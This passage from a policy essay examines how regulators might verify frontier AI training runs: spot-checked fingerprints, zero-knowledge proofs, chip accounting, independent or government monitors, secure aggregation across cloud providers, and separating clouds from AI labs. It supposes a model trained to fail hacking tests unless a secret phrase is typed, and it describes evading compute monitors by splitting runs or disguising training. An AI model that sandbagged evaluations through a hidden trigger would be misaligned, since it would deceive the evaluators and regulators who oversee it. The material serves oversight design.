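The number of blocks the customer has to check depends on the kind of cheating. If the provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 percent of the blocks would reveal it 87 percent of the time. If it tampered with 10 percent of the training examples, checking 20 percent of all blocks would reveal it only 36 percent of the time. But training data enters the model through its first layers, so checking 10 percent of the blocks in those layers would reveal the tampering 98 percent of the time.

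Safety monitoring would reverse the roles. The developer would record the fingerprints, and a regulator would choose the blocks and learn only whether they matched. The developer would also have to commit to its dataset before training, because the regulator, unlike the customer in the study, would not have supplied the data.

The reversal creates a problem that Jin and colleagues did not have. In their setup, the training itself runs on ordinary chips, whose operator can read the memory, which is harmless when the operator owns the model. A developer that rents from a competitor would also have to protect the whole training run, and would pay for both the encryption and the fingerprints.

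The records are also large. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a billion examples would take up about 87,000 terabytes, and a frontier model would need more per example.

The provider would again report how many chips the developer had used. It might also host the protected processors, but then the regulator would have to worry about physical attacks like those that broke Intel's and AMD's protection in 2025. Jin and colleagues left such attacks out of their study. The regulator could avoid the problem by putting the processors in a building that neither the developer nor the provider controls.

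### Replacing the rerun with a proof

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it or having anyone repeat it. The developer first rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to all the numbers in them. The verifier then sends random challenges. Each answer combines many equations, so a false number would almost certainly make an answer wrong. One common technique can check a sum of about a billion terms (2^30) in 30 short rounds.

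Such a proof requires no trust in a chip maker or the building's owner, but producing it takes a lot of computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network.

For language models, researchers have concentrated on proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured one system that does this, *VeriLoRA* (2025). With a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one training step took 38 seconds for an input of 64 tokens, 5,000 times as long as the step itself, and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens, 11,100 times as long. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and proving each step took 327 seconds.

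VeriLoRA's developers had reported that a proof took only about 1,000 times as long as the step. Their proofs took 122 to 249 seconds, similar to the other group's, so the two groups must have measured very different times for an ordinary step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reported 17 to 31 seconds per proof but did not give its model's size, so that figure is hard to compare.

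Even the lowest of these ratios would make a full proof of a frontier run far too expensive. At the price SpaceX was charging Anthropic in June, using 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $1.2 billion, and a proof that took 1,000 times as much computing would cost about $1.2 trillion. The proof would also have to cover changes to all the weights, not just to a small add-on.

Proving only a random sample of steps would take much less computing. Xia and colleagues suggested recording commitments throughout training and producing proofs later, on request. Suppose a 90-day run has a million steps and the verifier asks for proofs of 22 of them. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computing as the step itself, the proofs would add about 2 percent to the run's computing. At 11,100 times, they would add about 24 percent. As before, 22 checks give a 90 percent chance of catching a developer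 that falsified a tenth of the steps. Nobody has produced such a proof for a model anywhere near this size, and the memory it needs may be a bigger obstacle than the time.

A proof of training may also reveal commercially sensitive information. It hides the data and the weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that it does not hide the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which calculation the proof is about. A developer may have spent billions of dollars discovering that procedure. In principle, the developer could keep the procedure secret too and prove only one fact about it, such as the total number of operations, but that proof would take even more computation to produce.

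The provider doesn't help produce or check the proof, so it has no reason to see it. It would report only the number of chips and hours.

### Proving a test score instead

Liang and colleagues avoided most of the computation by proving the finished model's test score rather than how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions. The developer then runs the model on those questions and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score. The computation this requires does not depend on how long training took.

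The main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. Liang and colleagues timed these calculations separately, so a complete proof might take longer.

A regulator could use this method to check a model's score on a hacking test without seeing its weights. But the auditor has to know the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. The developer also sees the questions, so the auditor would need new ones each time.

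### The run that nobody declared

Even if Anthropic proved that it had followed every rule in a training run at Google, it could still have trained another model at Amazon without telling anyone. Shavit recommended that companies publish fingerprints of their training records, but acknowledged that the fingerprints could not show that a company had no other models.

To rule out a secret run, the verifier has to account for all the developer's chips. Scher and Thiergart described how a data center could keep a record of what its chips did, have the verifier check the entries, and show that too few chip-hours remained for a large secret run. The verifier would also need the provider's count of chips, as it would with a checking program.

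Reruns could make this accounting fairer to the developer. In the earlier example, 43 million chip-hours looked suspicious only because the monitor had overestimated the developer's efficiency. Rerunning a few segments would show how fast the developer's software was without making the developer explain its methods to the provider. The verifier should still be suspicious if the software is unusually slow, because a developer could hand over a slow version while using a faster one and running a secret job in the time saved.

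Each provider can count only its own chips. A government would have to add up the figures from every provider and from the developer's own data centers, without telling the providers the total.

When a company trains on its own chips, there is no separate provider to count them. Shavit proposed counting AI chips at the factories and keeping a directory of who owns each one. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. A count at the factory would cover the TPUs that Google uses for Gemini as well as the Nvidia chips it buys. It would miss chips sold before the directory began, unless their owners declared them.

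### Following the rules is not the same as being safe

Even a perfect proof, like a compute check, shows only that a developer followed a rule, not that its model is safe. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) treats zero-knowledge proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether a system complies with the law.

They also cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's cars recognized emissions tests and polluted less during them. A developer could similarly train a model to fail every question about hacking unless the user first typed a secret phrase. The model's low score would be real, and the proof of it would be valid.

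A developer could also prove the score of a weak model and then release a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggested using protected hardware to confirm that the tested and released models had the same weights. The provider could help by comparing fingerprints of the two models, without learning anything about either model's design.

Some safety questions also cannot be written as equations. To find out whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, an expert may have to read its answers, or a laboratory may have to test them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that checks relying on outside judgments or experiments cannot, in general, hide the secret from the verifier, even if the verifier spends much more time on the check.

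Their example is a company that wants to prove its secret drug molecule passes certain tests. A buyer who does not trust the company's results has to ask a laboratory to repeat the tests, and the buyer needs to know the molecule to do that.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a workaround, in which the laboratory digitally signs each result. The company can then prove that it holds signed results showing that the molecule passed, without revealing the molecule. An expert could sign judgments of an AI model's answers in the same way, and a regulator could verify the outcome without reading the answers. The expert would still have to read them, so the developer would need to find someone both it and the regulator trusted.

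## Could someone other than the provider do the monitoring?

If a developer and a regulator can agree on an outside expert to read a model's answers, they might also agree on an outsider to monitor the chips. The provider would then never receive the declarations and explanations from which its own AI lab could learn the most.

| Who monitors | What it learns | Whom it might favor | What it cannot see |
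|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | Readings and declarations from every developer it covers | Companies that pay it or give it access | Data centers it has no right to enter |
| Government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Domestic companies, political allies and its own suppliers | Most data centers abroad |
| Clearing house for providers | Each customer's total compute | The providers that fund it | What the jobs were, and who owns a shell company |
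| Provider with no AI lab | Bills, telemetry and declarations | Its largest customers | The customer's work at other sites |

If someone else did the monitoring, the provider would still have its billing and engineering data. Only separating the provider from its lab would keep that data from a rival.

### An independent monitor

When the European Commission approves a merger with conditions, it usually requires the companies to hire a monitoring trustee. The companies propose candidates and pay the fee, but the Commission approves the choice and the trustee reports to it.

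In 2017, the US Federal Trade Commission dealt with a problem much like the cloud companies'. Broadcom designed chips for Cisco and Brocade, the only two makers of a type of data center switch, and wanted to buy Brocade. Cisco had to tell Broadcom about its future products to get the chips. The Commission allowed the purchase on condition that Broadcom keep Cisco's information away from Brocade's staff, and its order provided for an outside monitor.

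Such monitors check whether a company's barrier works. A compute monitor could also take over some of the provider's monitoring work. It could own the probes on the power cables, analyze the readings on its own computer inside the building, and receive declarations directly from developers. The provider would supply the chip counts and let the monitor in.

Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside AI developers, though not inside compute providers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave office space and company equipment to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They can use Anthropic's internal tools on much the same terms as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the METR employees to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks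 they supervise.

METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to redact certain kinds of sensitive information and decides which information qualifies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and a compute monitor would handle this kind of information.

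Redaction can remove much of the important evidence from an outside evaluator's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

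A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A compute monitor could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing only "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each training run, which leaves little to redact. The public would still have to trust the answer, so the regulator should have the right to see the evidence behind it.

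OpenAI's program is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

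*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to review OpenAI's tests for model behavior such as deception. Transluce's staff have six weeks for the review, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

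Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

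All these evaluators examine developers, not compute providers. A METR evaluator working inside Anthropic could not find out whether Google's cloud staff had shown Anthropic's bill to the Gemini team. The developers also invited the evaluators in and can presumably end the arrangement. To enter data centers, a compute monitor would need a legal right that neither the provider nor the developer could withdraw.

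An outside monitor would also hold the secrets of several competitors at once. METR has some experience of this, because its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To prevent leaks, METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). A compute monitor could not rely on these measures alone, because somebody has to compare data from different providers to catch a run split between them.

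Hackers would be a serious threat to a small organization that held monitoring data. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Readings from every frontier cluster would probably attract more capable attackers, including governments.

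Money is another possible source of bias. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. A round-the-clock monitor would need a steady income, and one that providers hired directly might be afraid to upset them. It would be better for the regulator to collect a fee and hire the monitor itself. A fee of one cent per chip-hour would raise about $2.2 million from a 90-day run on 100,000 chips and add about 0.2 percent to the price SpaceX was charging in June.

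The law should also stop a developer from buying its monitor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A monitor hoping for a similar offer would have a strong reason not to annoy the developer it monitors.

### A government agency

A government agency has no competing AI product to sell, and it can demand information that an independent monitor would have to request. The US Trade Secrets Act also gives companies some protection, because a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without authorization can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job.

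The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that a company does not have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. If an agency plans to release a company's information, it generally has to warn the company, which can sue to stop the release.

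These rules mostly keep secrets from leaving the government and do much less to limit how officials use them. Without a purpose limitation, one agency might lawfully pass a developer's compute figures to another that was negotiating to buy the developer's services. Agencies also cannot use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold records from Congress.

Thieves can get into government computers too. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' unpublished earnings announcements. Traders used them to make at least $4.1 million, according to the Commission. A stolen training schedule would be harder to profit from as quickly, but a rival developer or foreign government might value it far more.

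Political misuse would be harder to prove than theft. An administration that favored one developer could repeatedly question that developer's competitors about their training runs. Each request might look reasonable, and a court would find months of questions harder to review than an order to stop a run.

Tax records are a useful comparison. Congress tightened their confidentiality in 1976, after President Richard Nixon's White House tried to use them against political opponents. Even so, a contractor for the tax agency gave President Trump's tax returns to the press and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024. A strict law can deter officials from abusing such records, but it cannot prevent every leak.

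Foreign developers would have another reason to object. If the French developer Mistral rented chips from an American company, its training plans would go to a government that wants American AI companies to outcompete it. Mistral could not vote that government out and might not trust a US court to protect its secrets. It could move to a European provider, leaving the US agency with less information than before.

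### How chemical inspectors protect secrets

An international body might be more acceptable to foreign customers. The same worry about commercial secrets arises under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial plants around the world. They inspected about 240 a year before the Covid pandemic.

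The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its territory, and it can refuse particular inspectors.

The treaty also provides for "managed access", which lets the host of an inspection hide things unrelated to weapons. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit a chemical test to whether a banned or controlled substance is present, so the test does not reveal the plant's recipe. Inspectors can choose at random which buildings to enter. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

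The treaty sets out these measures for challenge inspections, which one country can demand of another at short notice. It seems that no country has ever demanded one, so managed access has not had its hardest test. But companies have accepted routine visits for decades, and the main US chemical industry association lobbied for the treaty despite the risk to trade secrets.

Inspectors could use similar methods in a data center. They could count the racks while the engineers' screens were off, compare the number with the provider's records, and read sealed power meters without taking the readings off site. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, but that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of research. They also recommended interviews and whistleblower programs, through which an employee might reveal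 a secret run that no meter had recorded.

Chemical inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because the treaty lists the substances that matter, while no similar list exists of dangerous training methods. Most routine visits to commercial plants also last no more than a day. A training run can last for months, so an AI inspector would have to leave equipment behind and trust that nobody had tampered with it.

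Companies would also want to know who would pay for a leak. Under the treaty, the OPCW is not liable if its staff reveal a secret, so Congress let US companies seek compensation from the US government. When the Senate approved the treaty, it also required that chemical samples taken in the United States be analyzed there. An AI treaty would probably need similar concessions, and each one would make it harder for other countries to check American developers.

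### Adding up a run split between providers

Suppose a developer divides a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP among Google (4 × 10^25), Amazon (5 × 10^25) and Microsoft (3 × 10^25). No provider then sees a run above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues compared splitting a run this way to criminals splitting payments to avoid bank reporting rules. A provider can fairly easily spot a run divided among its own data centers, but it cannot see what the customer does elsewhere.

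Larger runs are harder to hide this way. To keep every part of a 10^27 FLOP run below 10^26, the developer would need more than ten providers, and the connections between them would slow the training.

Providers could send their records to a clearing house, which would add up each customer's compute. But sending the real figures would create a single file showing how much every developer rented from every provider. Partly because of antitrust law, Heim and colleagues suggested a system that would let providers exchange information without revealing sensitive details.

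Secure aggregation is one way to do this. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number. One provider adds it to its figure, and the other subtracts it from its own. Each provider keeps only the last two digits of its result, so the masked figure looks random. In this example, Google and Amazon share the number 37, Google and Microsoft share 81, and Amazon and Microsoft share 15.

| Provider | Real figure, in units of 10^25 FLOP | Calculation | Number sent |
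|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 4 + 37 + 81 = 122 | 22 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 − 37 + 15 = −17 | 83 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 3 − 81 − 15 = −93 | 7 |

Any negative result has 100 added to it, so −17 becomes 83. The three numbers sent add up to 112, and the last two digits give the true total of 12, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The random numbers cancel, so the clearing house learns the total but none of the three figures behind it.

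With n providers, provider i sends

yᵢ = xᵢ + Σ(j > i) rᵢⱼ − Σ(j < i) rⱼᵢ (mod M),

where xᵢ is its real figure, rᵢⱼ is the random number it shares with provider j, and M is a number larger than any possible total (100 in the example). In 2017, more than 100 Boston employers used a related method to pool payroll data for a study of pay gaps without showing each other their salaries.

Even with this mathematics, a provider could learn too much from the total. If Google saw the 12, it could subtract its own 4 and know that the developer was renting twice as much elsewhere. With only two providers, each could work out the other's figure exactly. The total should therefore go only to the regulator. A more complex calculation could reveal only whether the total had passed the threshold.

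Masking also hides false figures. A provider could report 1 instead of 5 to protect a valuable customer, and the masked figure would look just as random, so auditors would have to check some of the unmasked figures against bills. A customer could also rent through shell companies, and the clearing house would add up each company's figures separately unless the providers' identity checks had found the common owner.

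Even an accurate total, like a bill, does not show what the customer ran. Seferis and Fist argued in a 2025 paper that regulators can detect split runs. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that this depends on each provider correctly identifying the jobs on its own chips.

That condition is hard to meet when the customer is trying to cheat. For that paper, Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was about 92 percent accurate on average against kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, including some that exploited known weaknesses in earlier versions. But against the hardest, it was only 43 to 87 percent accurate. If Amazon mistook its part of the example run for inference, the clearing house would count 7 × 10^25 FLOP and miss the violation.

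Providers could look for jobs that pause and exchange data at the same moments, as the parts of a single run might. But that would require pooling detailed telemetry rather than one number per customer. It would make sense to do this only after a customer's total had passed the threshold, and to have the regulator make the comparison instead of the providers.

### Separating clouds from laboratories

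Google's knowledge of Anthropic's orders would be much less worrying if Google did not make Gemini. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed structural separation between layers of the AI industry, which would keep companies that control computing infrastructure from competing with developers that depend on it. Congress could make cloud companies sell their AI labs, or it could pass a narrower rule that only a provider without a competing model may host and monitor the largest training runs.

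Separation has precedents outside telecoms. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, partly because they competed with independent coal mines that needed their trains. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. To close that gap, an AI law would have to cover share ownership. If Google sold its own AI lab but kept its stake in Anthropic, it would still have a reason to help Anthropic against OpenAI.

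Fully separating compute providers from model developers would mean that the executives and planners who see customers' bills no longer work for a company with its own model, which no monitoring unit can achieve. A provider would also lose its reason to cut off a rival. But it might still be lenient with a customer that supplied a third of its revenue, so someone else would have to check its monitoring.

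Developers could lose an important source of money. By early 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had together invested about $24 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to public reports cited by Federal Trade Commission staff. A ban on such stakes would have slowed both companies when they had little revenue. It would hurt Anthropic less now that it earns billions of dollars a month, but a new developer might struggle to fund its first large cluster.

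The narrower rule would leave those investments alone but cause an immediate shortage of chips. Anthropic could no longer do its largest training runs at Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, and would have to compete with OpenAI for space at companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Those companies could then raise their prices. Applying the rule only to data centers built several years from now would give them time to expand.

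Lawmakers would also have to define "competing model." A strict definition could exclude even the newer chip-rental companies that Nvidia has invested in, because Nvidia releases its own models. But a loose definition could let a cloud company keep a lab by calling its models research projects.

Developers that own their data centers are the hardest case. If a law made Google choose between renting out chips and building Gemini, Google might keep the chips for Gemini, and its competitors would have fewer places to train. Under the narrower rule, Anthropic would have to leave Google's data centers, but Google could keep training Gemini there unless the rule also covered a company's own runs. If it did, Google would have to move Gemini to another company's chips or let an outsider monitor it. An outsider monitoring Gemini could also monitor Anthropic's runs, so Anthropic would not have to move.
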